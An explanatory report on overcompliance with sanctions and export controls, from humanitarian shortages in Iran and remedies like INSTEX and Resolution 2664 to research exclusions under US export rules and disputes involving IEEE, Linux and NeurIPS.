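Verdier gives the example of an American company that makes machines in Russia through a joint venture with an unsanctioned Russian partner. The venture is a Russian company, so it may sell to sanctioned Russian customers, but its chief executive is American and may not take part in those sales. She could recuse herself, but OFAC might not believe that someone who runs the company had stayed out of them. Dozens of questions like this arise when new sanctions begin, and OFAC's published answers take time and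 cannot cover every case.

A firm can also be penalized when it has a careful legal argument. Applied Materials shipped American chipmaking equipment to China through South Korea. BIS rejected the argument, borrowed from customs law, that work done in South Korea had changed the equipment enough to remove it from US control (Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026)). The company paid a penalty of twice the value of the transactions, the legal maximum. Other firms may therefore avoid even lawful sales that come close to the limit, especially since US courts gave agencies wide deference on such questions, as Verdier noted in 2023.

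The rules can also change suddenly. On September 29, 2025, BIS extended Entity List restrictions, effective immediately, to every foreign company at least half owned by listed companies (Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists*, 2025). An exporter that knew a customer had a listed owner but could not determine the size of the owner's stake had to seek a license. Six weeks later, BIS suspended the rule for a year as part of a deal in which China suspended its own rare earth controls (Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*). Exporters that had rushed to trace their customers' owners then had to plan for the rule's possible return.

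The November 2026 rule on AI chips also took effect on the day it was published. BIS expects chip exporters and data centers to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for any direct or indirect ownership from China and the other countries the rule covers. Tracing a chain of shell companies costs about the same for a small university order as for a large commercial one, so the university's order is more likely to go unfilled.

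Some firms withdraw from business before a rule forbids it. A company may cut ties with a Russian bank that it can still lawfully use, because it expects sanctions on that bank and does not want to break contracts in a hurry when the sanctions take effect.

### Reputation

More than 1,200 companies left Russia or cut back their business there after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, by one prominent count that Verdier cites. In many cases the law did not require it. Researchers at Yale published lists of which companies had left and which had stayed, and customers could shame those that stayed.

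A firm can suffer reputational harm without violating the rules. A newspaper can embarrass a chipmaker for supplying a Chinese laboratory even if BIS approved every shipment. Reputational harm is a separate term on the right-hand side of the formula, and neither a license nor a safe harbor removes it. If reputation is the main reason a firm refuses, clearer rules will do little to change its decision.

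### Screening software

Large banks use software to compare the names in each payment with sanctions lists. Names are unreliable identifiers because many people share them and transliteration from Arabic, Persian or Chinese produces several spellings of the same name. Exact matching therefore misses listed people, while looser matching stops payments involving people who are not on the lists.

In another invented example, a bank handles a million payments, of which 100 are illegal. Its software catches all 100 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. This gives staff 10,099 alerts, of which fewer than one in a hundred are genuine. If reviewing an alert costs $50 and the payment earns the bank $20, the bank loses money even when the customer is innocent, so it may prefer to close accounts that keep triggering alerts.

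Screening by nationality is easier than checking whether an exception applies, but less precise. A bank, for example, can reject every payment that mentions Iran without checking whether the payment is exempt. Cutting off everyone is even simpler. After the June 2026 order on foreign access to two of its models, Anthropic shut them down for all users.

Trying to avoid false alarms can look suspicious. Several foreign banks removed references to sanctioned countries from payment messages before sending them to New York. They said they had already checked the payments abroad and wanted only to keep American filters from stopping lawful ones. Prosecutors treated this as concealment, and many of the banks paid large fines.

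### Why governments may want overcompliance

Critics often complain that overcompliance defeats the purpose of targeted sanctions. Governments write detailed rules to spare most people, but timid firms turn those rules back into something like an embargo. Joy Gordon (2025), of Loyola University Chicago, attributes much of the harm to ambiguous rules and heavy enforcement, which together lead companies to avoid risk.

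Verdier accepts most of that description but disagrees that firms or governments are making a mistake. In his view, the companies are responding sensibly to uncertainty. He cites older work in law and economics showing that vague legal standards generally lead people to do more than the law requires. And a compliance officer who must review many transactions quickly can only make broad judgments about risk.

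Officials may have good reasons to leave rules vague. Sanctioned governments can use intelligence services and front companies to evade sanctions, and they can use a precise rule to learn exactly what to avoid. Writing more guidance also takes time, which officials may not think low-value trade justifies. Many sanctions are meant to hurt an economy, so when a firm refuses a lawful deal, it may add to the pressure. Verdier also mentions a less flattering explanation, which is that lawyers and consultants earn more from vague rules and may influence the agencies that write them.

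The last of the officials' reasons applies only partly to controls on AI. If BIS wants to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies, it may not mind when an American supplier turns down a Chinese customer it could lawfully serve. But BIS gains nothing when a supplier refuses a hospital in Brazil or the UK AI Security Institute. Verdier makes a similar distinction between sanctions and money-laundering rules, since blocking an innocent person's payment does nothing to stop money laundering.

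Verdier also makes an exception for harm to innocent third parties, such as patients who cannot get medicine. The firm counts its own margin but not what the sale is worth to the patient. If the equipment in the first example would save the hospital $50,000, the company still expects to lose $3,500 and refuses the sale. Officials may also give the patient less weight, since they answer for the political aims of the sanctions. He therefore sees a case for outside pressure on governments and for making permitted transactions easier.

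Forcing firms to deal may not work. The EU's Blocking Statute forbids European companies to comply with certain US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. According to Emmanuel Breen, a legal scholar whom Verdier cites, the statute may have made overcompliance worse. A company that refused only the deals covered by US sanctions would reveal that it was obeying them, so a company that fears US enforcement can leave Cuba entirely and cite concerns about its reputation or money laundering.

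OFAC has tried to reassure banks instead. When it issued its humanitarian licenses in December 2022, it told them they could reasonably rely on information they receive in the ordinary course of business, unless they know or have reason to know that a payment falls outside the license. This lowers the cost of checking and the legal risk. Verdier still expected a limited effect, because many aid payments earn a bank so little that even a modest check makes them unprofitable. He suggested that governments might subsidize the checks. In the hospital example, though, a subsidy covering the full $1,500 would still leave the company with an expected loss of $2,000 unless its legal risk also fell.

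## What overcompliance did to medicine and aid

The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018 and had restored its sanctions by November. They included secondary sanctions, which punish foreigners for dealing with Iran even if no American takes part. Selling medicine to Iran remained legal. OFAC had authorized exports of food, medicine and basic medical supplies, and in 2013 it told foreign companies that they could sell these goods and finance the sales. But the sales could not involve anyone under certain US sanctions, such as Iran's Revolutionary Guard or a listed Iranian bank.

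That condition soon became much harder to meet. In November 2018 the Treasury listed at least 37 Iranian banks, according to *Maximum Pressure* (2019), Human Rights Watch's investigation of the sanctions' effects on health. A foreign bank that refused a payment for medicine might have been overcomplying out of excess caution, or it might have correctly judged that the Iranian bank involved was off limits. Pharmacies run out of medicine either way, so it is impossible to tell from shortages alone which happened.

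### Mölnlycke's dressings

Epidermolysis bullosa is a rare genetic disease that makes the skin blister and tear from slight friction. Patients need dressings that they can change without pulling skin away. Many in Iran relied on Mepilex, a silicone-coated foam from the Swedish company Mölnlycke Health Care. *Iran's 'butterfly children' impacted by sanctions and corruption* (Kermalli, 2020) reports that Iran has an estimated 800 to 1,200 patients at any time. The government gave patients free dressings through the charity EB Home.

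In March 2019 Mölnlycke wrote to the charity's director that, because of US sanctions, it would do no business relating to Iran for the time being, even business under an exception to the sanctions. The Iranian Center for International Criminal Law's *Complaint to the Swedish National Contact Point* (2021) quotes these statements. They are unusually strong evidence of overcompliance, because Mölnlycke was ruling out even sales that the law allowed.

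The harm is harder to measure. An Iranian specialist described six young patients who suffered bleeding, infection and severe pain after losing the dressings, according to The Intercept's *Children Are Dying Because Companies Are Too Scared to Sell Medicine* (2023). EB Home told Kermalli that at least 15 children with the disease had died in the past year, and the 2021 complaint put the deaths at nearly 30. Severe forms of the disease can kill, and neither figure comes with an estimate of how many patients would have died anyway. Three of the nine people named in the complaint died in 2018, before the company's letter, although the complaint says supplies stopped that year.

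The complaint went to a Swedish government office that hears cases under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. It argued that Mölnlycke should at least have explored selling under the humanitarian exception, and asked that the company resume sales and compensate patients. Mölnlycke disputed the allegations. The OECD's *Iranian Center for International Criminal Law & Mölnlycke Health Care* records that the office rejected the case in November 2021 because it found that the guidelines did not cover either request. The office recommended only that the company be clearer and more open about how it assesses the effects of such decisions. OECD Watch, a network that monitors these cases, objected that Mölnlycke had never shown that it consulted the people affected.

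Patients did get some dressings through the UN children's agency, UNICEF, which bought them with money from European governments. In 2020 Germany paid for 5.8 metric tons of Mölnlycke's dressings, which UNICEF shipped to Iran's Health Ministry. Sweden financed another shipment of specialized dressings in August 2022, according to UNICEF (2022). But UNICEF described the 2020 shipment as a one-time delivery, and it came to only about 5 to 7 kilograms per patient. Some patients also feared that the dressings would end up on the black market.

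### Banks and suppliers

Human Rights Watch interviewed 27 people between November 2018 and October 2019, including doctors, importers, drug company employees and lawyers. It also wrote to 27 companies that had sold medical products to Iran, but three declined to give information and the other 24 never replied. Iran did not respond to the organization's request to visit. This evidence shows how some refusals happened but not how common they were. Human Rights Watch called overcompliance "a significant factor" in the problem and did not treat it as the only one.

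Some banks got the law wrong. In 2019 one bank told clients that ingredients for medicines were not medicine, and that it would only consider payments for ingredients from its own country, although OFAC's guidance allowed ingredients from any country. A British sanctions lawyer said that banks often made a payment after she threatened to sue, so those payments were probably lawful. But the process took so long that some of her clients gave up on Iran.

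Other suppliers were willing to sell but could not get paid. In September 2018 Coloplast, a Danish maker of urology products, told its Iranian distributor that sanctions did not cover its products, but that international banks had stopped handling transactions with Iran. The French company Roquette, which makes starch for medical uses, instead said it expected that ignoring the American announcement would hurt its operations in the United States. Iran's foreign minister published Roquette's letter and three others. He presumably chose them to make his case, but they are still the companies' own explanations.

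Aid groups also had trouble getting banks to transfer money. The Norwegian Refugee Council, which helps Afghan refugees in Iran, spent a year looking for a bank that would transfer money from its donors. It paid hundreds of thousands of euros for legal advice to convince banks that the transfers were lawful, but still found none. An American relief group had an OFAC license to help after the Iranian floods of March 2019, but could not send the money through an American bank. It had to send it through Canada by hawala, an informal network of money brokers.

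In September 2019 the United States sanctioned Iran's central bank again, this time under counterterrorism powers. A former OFAC official wrote that humanitarian trade could no longer involve the central bank. Within weeks, an Iranian importers' association reported that South Korean banks had cut off their Iranian customers. These banks may have been obeying the law, unlike the bank that misread the rules on ingredients.

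### What the numbers can and cannot separate

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that supports strong sanctions on Iran, makes the best argument that there was no general collapse in medical trade. Its *Trade Data Shows Sanctions Have Little Impact on Iranian Pharma Imports* (2020) reports that total EU exports to Iran fell by about half from 2018 to 2019, from €8.9 billion to €4.5 billion, while pharmaceutical exports fell by only about 5 percent, from €738 million to €698 million. Pharmaceutical exports had been €864 million in 2016, but most of the decline since then came before 2019, the first full year of sanctions.

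Pharmaceutical exports would have fallen much further if most European companies and banks had refused all medical trade, but a national total would barely change if a dressing used by a thousand people became unavailable. Iran says it produces 97 percent of the medicines it consumes. The remaining 3 percent made up roughly 30 percent of the market's value in 2018, and most of these imports treated rare diseases and cancers. Human Rights Watch found no acute nationwide lack of medicine, and the shortages it described mostly affected patients who depended on particular imports.

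Stable spending can also hide higher prices. From June 2018 to June 2019, Iran paid €8,464 per 100 kilograms of European pharmaceuticals, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *Why Iran Pays More for Each Kilogram of European Medicine* (2019). Pakistan paid €7,509, Russia €5,707 and Turkey €5,645. Refusals could explain part of the difference, since an importer with few willing banks and sellers has to accept their terms. But the weak Iranian currency, middlemen and changes in what Iran imported are also possible causes, according to the article.

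Studies of patients and pharmacies measure shortages more directly. In a study of 242 Iranian epilepsy patients that Human Rights Watch cites, 72 percent of those using imported drugs reported significant difficulty getting them between August 2018 and February 2019, compared with 30 percent of those using Iranian-made drugs. Both groups lived through the same inflation, so the comparison removes some of the effects of the domestic economy. It does not isolate overcompliance, because a lack of foreign currency can also block imports, even when a seller and a bank are willing.

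*The Impact of the Sanctions Made Against Iran*, an earlier study of asthma medicines, found a different pattern. It compared availability at 40 pharmacies in Tehran in the summers of 2012 and 2013, before and after banking sanctions took effect. The availability of imported medicines fell by 19 percent and that of Iranian-made medicines by 42 percent. The share of pharmacies that could supply all the essential asthma medicines fell from 60 to 28 percent. Foreign companies' refusal to sell finished drugs could not directly explain the larger fall in Iranian-made ones, although Iranian manufacturers also import ingredients. The study had no comparison group, so it could not separate the effect of the sanctions from other changes in Iran that year.

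Currency shortages are probably the largest confounder. The Swiss company Novartis makes a drug that removes excess iron from the blood of people with thalassemia, an inherited blood disease. It told The Intercept that it had supplied thalassemia medicines continuously since 2019, and that the main obstacle was how little foreign currency the Iranian government provided for imports. According to IMF figures in the same article, Iran's accessible reserves fell from $122.5 billion in 2018 to $4 billion in 2020, with the rest frozen by sanctions. Novartis has an interest in blaming someone else, but if it is right, even a supplier with no fear of prosecution would have sold less.

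The Iran Thalassemia Society, a patients' group, attributes at least 650 deaths since 2018 to the loss of imported medicine. Its count does not separate cases where a supplier refused to sell from cases where the government had no euros to pay. The society sued OFAC to restore supplies, but an American court dismissed the case because the society had not established standing, the right to bring the claim.

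Iran's own policies made matters worse. To keep essential imports cheap, the government sold importers dollars for 42,000 rials each when the market price was about 116,000. Anyone who obtained dollars for medicine and resold them could nearly triple their money, and Iranian newspapers reported that well-connected companies misused the scheme. Interviewees in *Challenge of Politico-Economic Sanctions on Pharmaceutical Procurement in Iran* also complained that insurers held the money for medicines but were insolvent. More recently, Common Dreams reported that a doctor in Tehran blamed a US naval blockade for rising drug prices and a halt in vaccine imports.

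Comparisons between countries do not establish how much harm overcompliance caused. *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems*, a systematic review, describes one study in which UN sanctions reduced life expectancy more than US sanctions did. Another, on child mortality, found the opposite pattern but may have adjusted less well for differences between countries. Both studies estimate the total effect of sanctions, and overcompliance accounts for only part of it.

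### Aid groups and their banks

The Charity & Security Network (2017) commissioned what it called the first empirical study of how banks treat American nonprofits that work abroad. The study, funded by the Gates Foundation, used a survey, focus groups and interviews. About two-thirds of the nonprofits reported trouble with financial services. The figures below come from Devex's *De-risking is causing significant banking problems for two-thirds of US nonprofits* and Torbati (2017), *Most U.S. aid groups working abroad hobbled by banking barriers*.

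| Problem | Share of nonprofits |
|---|---|
| Delayed wire transfers | 37% |
| Higher fees | 33% |
| Banking problems constantly or regularly | 15% |
| A bank refused to open an account | 10% |
| A bank closed an account | 6% |

The two-thirds figure suggests more overcompliance than the survey can establish. It includes delays and unusual requests for documents, which may be part of a legitimate check. Refused and closed accounts are better evidence, but far fewer groups reported them, and a nonprofit often does not know why a bank turned it away. The survey also covered rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, so sanctions caused only some of the problems reported.

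Part of the banks' wariness goes back to 2001, when the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, called nonprofits "particularly vulnerable" to terrorist abuse. The task force has since softened its position, but *Together Project Roundtable on Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (Hall, 2017) reports that banks still tend to see charities as risky and expensive customers. Small groups had more trouble than large ones in the 2017 survey, which fits the firm's calculation in the previous section.

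More recent accounts describe similar problems but do not measure them in the same way. Jenkins, writing for an association of sanctions specialists, reported that aid agencies in Afghanistan were still cut off from funds after the UN Security Council exempted aid from its asset freeze there. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, says that companies have left sanctioned countries altogether and that some aid agencies have done so too, because they lack the staff to work out what the rules allow. In those cases the charity itself is overcomplying. The causes are hard to separate in Afghanistan, where a group that cannot move money may be facing a cautious foreign bank, a failing local one or both.

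### Guidance and comfort letters

Governments have tried to change banks' minds by explaining the law. They publish guidance on how agencies interpret their rules, and they issue comfort letters to tell a particular company or bank that the government does not object to a described transaction.

The Iranian case gives little reason to think that guidance alone would do much to prevent overcompliance. OFAC's 2013 guidance had been public for five years when Coloplast's banks stopped handling its payments. The guidance still left banks to check every party and bear the risk of a mistake. American officials also undercut it by discouraging business in Iran. In May 2019 the US ambassador to Germany, Richard Grenell, said that people could do as much business in Iran as they liked, but that the United States had a say over their visas.

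Human Rights Watch asked the US government to state publicly, at the highest level, that banks faced no legal or financial risk in permitted humanitarian trade. OFAC could not easily promise this, because an exporter can always be wrong about its customer. Officials can more easily give a letter about one transaction, since they can look at the parties first. The Norwegian Refugee Council's legal advice, by contrast, came from private lawyers, whose opinions do not bind a prosecutor.

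### The Swiss Humanitarian Trade Arrangement

Under the Swiss Humanitarian Trade Arrangement, a payment channel for humanitarian supplies to Iran, exporters and banks had to give the Swiss economic affairs office, SECO, detailed information about their Iranian partners and transactions. In return, the US Treasury would assure the banks that the payments complied with American law, according to the Swiss government's *Payment mechanism for humanitarian supplies to Iran to take effect*. Any company based in Switzerland could apply, even if Americans owned it. The Treasury also licensed certain humanitarian transactions with Iran's central bank, so the arrangement addressed an actual legal restriction as well as banks' fears of breaking the law.

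Switzerland began developing the arrangement in the autumn of 2018, but it became fully operational only in February 2020. Bourse & Bazaar reported that the US National Security Council had delayed it. In January 2020 the two governments announced the first transactions, worth €2.3 million, for cancer and transplant drugs. That was about 1.5 percent of the value of Switzerland's ordinary pharmaceutical exports to Iran in 2018. Swissinfo reported that during the pandemic SECO confirmed a completed sale by a Swiss drugmaker, without naming the company or giving a value, and said it had approved several more companies.

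The arrangement changed what some companies and banks were willing to do, and Novartis reported using it. The banks involved no longer had to rely on their own reading of the law, and the exporters' reports gave the Treasury a reason to trust them. But a Danish exporter such as Coloplast could not join unless it had a Swiss company, and Treasury assurances could not supply the foreign currency that Novartis said Iran was short of.

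### INSTEX

France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up INSTEX in January 2019 to let companies trade with Iran without sending money into or out of the country. Suppose a German company sells medicine to Iran, and a French company buys Iranian pistachios for the same amount. The French buyer pays the German seller, the Iranian medicine importer pays the pistachio exporter, and no bank has to make a payment between Europe and Iran.

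INSTEX completed one transaction, a March 2020 sale of blood treatment medication worth around €500,000, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*. That is less than 0.1 percent of the EU's pharmaceutical exports to Iran in 2019. INSTEX's shareholders, by then ten European governments, decided to close it in March 2023.

INSTEX's shareholders blamed Iran for its failure. Their statement, published by the German Federal Foreign Office as *Joint statement by Germany, France and the United Kingdom (E3) on INSTEX* (2023), said that European exporters, mainly of humanitarian goods, had shown strong and sustained demand, but that Iran, for political reasons, had agreed to only one transaction. The governments were closing their own failed project, so they had a motive to blame Iran. But if exporters did want to use INSTEX, many of them were willing to sell to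 Iran and were held back by the difficulty of getting paid.

The design relied on offsetting payments, which only works if goods travel in both directions. European purchases of Iranian oil ended in May 2019, after the United States canceled the waivers that had allowed them, leaving Europe with far fewer imports from Iran to offset its sales of medicine. The United States also opposed the project, which gave any company with American business a reason to stay away. Swiss exporters did not have that worry because Switzerland had obtained American consent for its channel.

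### Resolution 2664

Resolution 2664, the UN's standing exception for humanitarian aid, covers far more countries than either trade channel. In Yemen and north-west Syria, for example, aid groups can now pay unavoidable taxes and utility bills to listed authorities without fear of violating UN sanctions, according to IPI Global Observatory's *One Year On* (2023).

Banks may have become somewhat more accommodating. One organization told the same publication that banks had investigated fewer of its payments in the months after the resolution. The International Peace Institute (2024) concluded that the resolution had already made it easier for aid groups to use financial and other private services. Neither finding measures how much more aid arrived, and the first comes from a single organization. Several governments, including the United States, also introduced their own exceptions at about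 the same time, which makes the resolution's effect hard to isolate. The United Nations (2023) acknowledged a similar difficulty in measuring how much harm UN sanctions do, because states impose their own sanctions too.

The resolution applies to UN asset freezes, but the penalties that banks fear most come from national authorities, so much of the risk to banks remains. Crystal (2023), in *Landmark UN Humanitarian Sanctions Exemption Is a Massive Win*, therefore argued that the resolution's effect would depend on how governments implemented it. Even with the resolution in place, the Stimson Center found banks and suppliers refusing work that it allows.

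Nearly two years after the resolution passed, the International Peace Institute said there had been no reported evidence of listed groups diverting aid under it, which some governments had feared would happen. Some diversion could have gone unnoticed, but if it had been frequent or large, those governments would have had good reason to publicize it before the Council dropped the two-year limit on the exception for Al-Qaida and Islamic State sanctions.

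## How export law protects research and publishing

Unlike a company selling medicine to Iran, an American scientist publishing a paper usually needs no government permission, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) places published information and most academic research outside the Export Administration Regulations. In practice, these exclusions work like an exemption in sanctions law, since nobody has to apply. But BIS created them by regulation and can narrow them by issuing another rule.

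### Published information

Under section 734.7, BIS treats technology or software as published once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further dissemination. An article in a journal open to any subscriber, a talk at an open conference and a file on a public website all qualify. The current text has no price limit, but the earlier rule was stricter. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the Commerce Department told a database seller that otherwise controlled software was exempt from the license requirement if its price did not exceed the cost of production and distribution, or if a public library held a copy.

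The exclusion also protects unpublished work. An author may send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, editors, reviewers or conference organizers, as long as the author intends to make it public if it is accepted.

BIS has made two exceptions to the exclusion for published information. Some encryption source code stays under the EAR after publication unless it meets separate requirements. Under an exception added in 2020, the EAR also covers files posted online that a 3D printer or similar machine can use directly to make a firearm frame or receiver. Both exceptions concern files that do something when a machine runs them, as model weights do. Weights that anyone may download and pass on generally count as published today, but BIS could write a third exception for them. BIS would probably face a lawsuit if it did, since the Harvard Law Review describes the exclusion as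 expressing First Amendment values of free access to information.

Letting millions of people use a model over the internet does not publish its weights, because none of those users can copy the file.

### Fundamental research

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was collecting military technology from open scientific meetings. After the Defense Department objected in August 1982, authors withdrew more than 100 papers from an optical engineering conference in San Diego. That year, a National Academy of Sciences panel reported that universities accounted for very little of the technology the Soviet Union was obtaining.

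President Reagan set the policy for federally funded fundamental research in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189. If the government wants to control the results, it should classify them. Otherwise it should leave the research alone, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Contract Accord 7*, UIDP's guide for contracts between universities and companies, quotes this exception from the directive. The exception is large because export controls rest on a statute. A later president could also replace the directive, because it is a statement of presidential policy.

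In practice, exporters rely on the exclusion in section 734.8 of the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines fundamental research there as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are normally published and shared widely, and which the researchers have not agreed to restrict to protect business secrets or national security. The source of funding does not matter, and a company's laboratory can qualify as well as a university's. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication counts whether or not a journal ever accepts it.

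Researchers lose the exclusion if they give up their freedom to publish. A sponsor may review a draft to check that it does not reveal the sponsor's confidential information, or briefly delay publication to protect a patent, without affecting the exclusion. If the sponsor has a general right to veto publication, section 734.8 does not cover the results until that right expires.

This creates an awkward incentive for safety research. Suppose a group discovers a training method that strips the safeguards from a model, and keeps it secret because criminals could use it. Under a note to section 734.8, technology that a researcher decides to restrict becomes subject to the EAR. If the group had posted the method online, the EAR would not have limited who it could discuss the method with. Because it kept the method secret, it may need a license to share it with a colleague at a Chinese university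 on the Entity List. It could probably still send the method to the UK AI Security Institute without a license, because most unlisted technology doesn't need one to go to Britain.

Many safety findings are not controlled, because the EAR control information only if it is "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use some item. For example, a measurement of how often a model lies is probably not technology.

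### A project with a foreign student

A university in Ohio might be studying whether language models conceal their reasoning, and one of the doctoral students on the project might be a Chinese citizen on a student visa. Showing her controlled technology or source code would be a deemed export to China.

The first risk arises when the university signs the grant. If it agrees to let the sponsor approve publications or keep foreign citizens off the team, it gives up the exclusion, as Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Fundamental Research Exclusion Exemption* warns staff. Here the sponsor asks for neither, so the student can join.

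A researcher takes a course on machine learning, reads published papers and downloads an open-weight model. None of this needs a license, because BIS excludes published material and what universities teach in their catalog courses. She and her colleagues write a program that detects concealed reasoning. Because they intend to publish it, her colleagues can discuss the unfinished code with her and email a draft to a co-author in Beijing without a license.

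Next, an AI company lends the group the weights of an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement. The weights are an input to the research, not a result, and section 734.8 does not cover technology released to researchers for use in their work. The University of Hawaii gives its researchers the same warning about data from sponsors. According to the Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release of technology. The group's university therefore has to find out whether the weights need a license for China. No general control on weights has applied since BIS withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, but BIS can still require a license for a particular company's model. If it has done so, the student cannot open the files until BIS grants a deemed-export license.

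The group also buys a server with advanced AI chips. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* notes that the exclusion does not cover controlled equipment, so sending the server to the co-author in Beijing would require a license, no matter how open the experiment is. The student may still use the server in Ohio, because running a program on a machine does not normally reveal how to build the machine. She might need a license to read the manufacturer's confidential engineering documents, but not to run software the manufacturer supplied only as object code, because the deemed-export rule does not cover object code.

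Finally, the AI company offers to buy the detection method if the group keeps it secret. If the group agrees, the method becomes subject to the EAR. The university then has to classify it before anyone shows the student further improvements, even if she invented the original method. If the parties later drop the secrecy agreement, the method qualifies for the exclusion again.

Universities sometimes describe the exclusion more narrowly than BIS does. The University of Hawaii tells its researchers that the exclusion covers work at accredited institutions in the United States, and the University of South Florida tells its researchers that it does not cover research abroad. Section 734.8 contains neither limit. Hawaii's description combines the EAR with the State Department's arms-export rules, which protect only accredited American institutions. A single strict policy is easier for a compliance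 office to run, but staff who follow it may refuse collaborations that the EAR would allow.

### Editing papers from Iran

The first of several disputes over what a publisher may do arose from sanctions law. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American professional body that publishes many engineering journals, asked OFAC whether it could edit papers by Iranian authors. In September 2003 OFAC replied that the IEEE could publish a finished manuscript, but that reordering sentences, correcting grammar or replacing words could be a prohibited service to the author.

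OFAC read the Berman Amendment, which exempts information from sanctions, as covering only works that already existed in full. Under that reading, an editor who improved a paper was helping to create a new work, which the exemption did not cover. The distinction made little sense for science, because reviewers are meant to improve papers and authors writing in a second language often need the most editing.

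OFAC reversed itself in April 2004 and accepted that IEEE's peer review and copyediting were exempt. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reports that this let IEEE's journals keep handling papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. But OFAC had answered only IEEE's question, so a publisher that wanted to commission a book from an Iranian novelist, or work closely with her on revisions, still could not be sure this was legal. In September 2004 groups representing publishers and writers sued.

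That December, OFAC issued a general license for publishing, with versions for Cuba, Iran and Sudan. It permitted the ordinary work of publishing books, journals and newspapers, including paying advances, commissioning new work and editing the substance of a text. It excluded dealings with the sanctioned governments, but did not count universities and research institutes as part of those governments. Without this exception, the license would not have covered most of the scientists it was meant for, since many work at state universities.

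The fix was good but incomplete, because OFAC never gave up its narrow reading of the Berman Amendment. Publishers that do more than light editing therefore depend on a license that OFAC can withdraw. OFAC's August 2026 suspension of Iran licenses covered conference services but not publishing. An American journal can therefore still edit an Iranian's paper, but an American conference may need a specific license before the paper's author can take part.

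### Huawei's reviewers

BIS added the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019. Within two weeks, IEEE told its journal editors that Huawei employees could still submit their own papers but could no longer review or edit papers, or see other people's manuscripts before acceptance. IEEE was apparently worried that an unpublished manuscript might contain American technology, which nobody could send to Huawei without a license.

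Chinese academics objected. Zhang Haixia, a Peking University professor, resigned from two IEEE editorial boards, and the China Computer Federation suspended its cooperation with IEEE's communications society. IEEE asked the Commerce Department for clarification and lifted the restriction after a few days, in early June.

Since 2016, section 734.7 of the EAR has excluded manuscripts sent to "domestic or foreign" reviewers from the regulations. The Entity List restricts only items that are subject to the EAR, so Huawei's listing gave BIS no control over an ordinary paper under review. IEEE had lawyers and long experience with sanctions, but it still excluded Huawei reviewers before asking whether the law required it. Excluding people first is safer for an organization that is unsure of the law, as it is for a bank.

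### Technical standards

The same listing caused a more lasting problem for companies that write technical standards, the shared specifications that allow one firm's phone to work on another's network. Engineers from rival companies debate proposals for these standards in committee meetings. Huawei was an important member of many committees, and American companies feared that answering its engineers' questions would release technology to a listed company. Some stopped contributing, so a control meant to weaken Huawei reduced American participation in those meetings while Huawei's engineers could still take part.

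BIS took 13 months to issue its first fix, a June 2020 rule that let companies release certain low-sensitivity technology to Huawei without a license in order to develop standards. The rule covered only Huawei and its listed affiliates, so American engineers still had to worry if another listed company was present. In September 2022 BIS extended the permission to everyone on the Entity List and added software, including some for encryption.

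Since July 2024, qualifying technology and software released for standards work has not been subject to the EAR under section 734.10, so participants need not check which BIS list each person involved is on. The standard must still be public or intended to become public. The technology must also be unlisted, be controlled only for antiterrorism reasons, or fall into a few named categories of encryption and space technology.

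A common method for testing AI models would probably meet both conditions, but confidential chip designs controlled for national security would not, even if engineers wanted them for a safety standard. The exclusion has no effect on sanctions, so restrictions on dealing with a company blocked by OFAC still apply, whatever the topic of discussion.

### Linux maintainers

Linux is the open-source core of the operating systems that run Android phones and most servers. Volunteers and company employees around the world propose changes, and maintainers decide which to accept for their part of the code. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer, removed about a dozen people with Russian ties from the official list of maintainers. He cited "various compliance requirements" and said they could return if they supplied "sufficient documentation", but he didn't name the law or the documents.

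Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, refused to reverse the decision. Another senior developer, James Bottomley, then gave the missing explanation. A person could not be listed as a maintainer if their employer was on OFAC's list of blocked persons, was subject to an OFAC sanctions program, or was owned or controlled by a company on that list. Bottomley also apologized for how the project had handled the removals.

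Publishing its code did little to protect the Linux project, because the concern was sanctions. Anyone in Russia can still download the code, but reviewing a maintainer's changes and working with him to improve them looks more like a continuing service than the sale of a finished book. It is unclear whether OFAC would have penalized the project for this work. Some of the removed maintainers worked for blocked companies, so this is a weaker case of overcompliance than IEEE's. The project removed people before telling them which rule applied, a failure it could easily have avoided.

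### The NeurIPS dispute of 2026

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), run by a foundation in California, is one of the most important in AI research. On March 23, 2026, it announced in its handbook for that year's conference that it would not accept papers from institutions under US sanctions. The handbook linked to a government search tool to identify these institutions.

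The tool covered far more than OFAC's list of blocked persons. According to Wired's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, it included companies on the Entity List and on another list of firms with alleged ties to the Chinese military, and the change would have affected researchers at Huawei and Tencent. American law does not prohibit publishing these companies' papers, though it limits business with them. For example, Americans may not trade shares of companies on OFAC's list of Chinese military companies.

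Zhan (2026), in *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!*, reported that the China Computer Federation responded on March 25 by urging all Chinese computer scientists to stop submitting papers and reviewing for NeurIPS. It also threatened to drop the conference from its list of recommended venues. Two days later, the government-backed China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) stopped funding travel to the conference. Under CAST's *Statement* (2026), applicants for its projects could no longer present NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements.

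People outside China objected too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to review for the conference, although she had no connection to a listed institution. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told The Transmitter that the policy as first written would have been "pointless and self-destructive".

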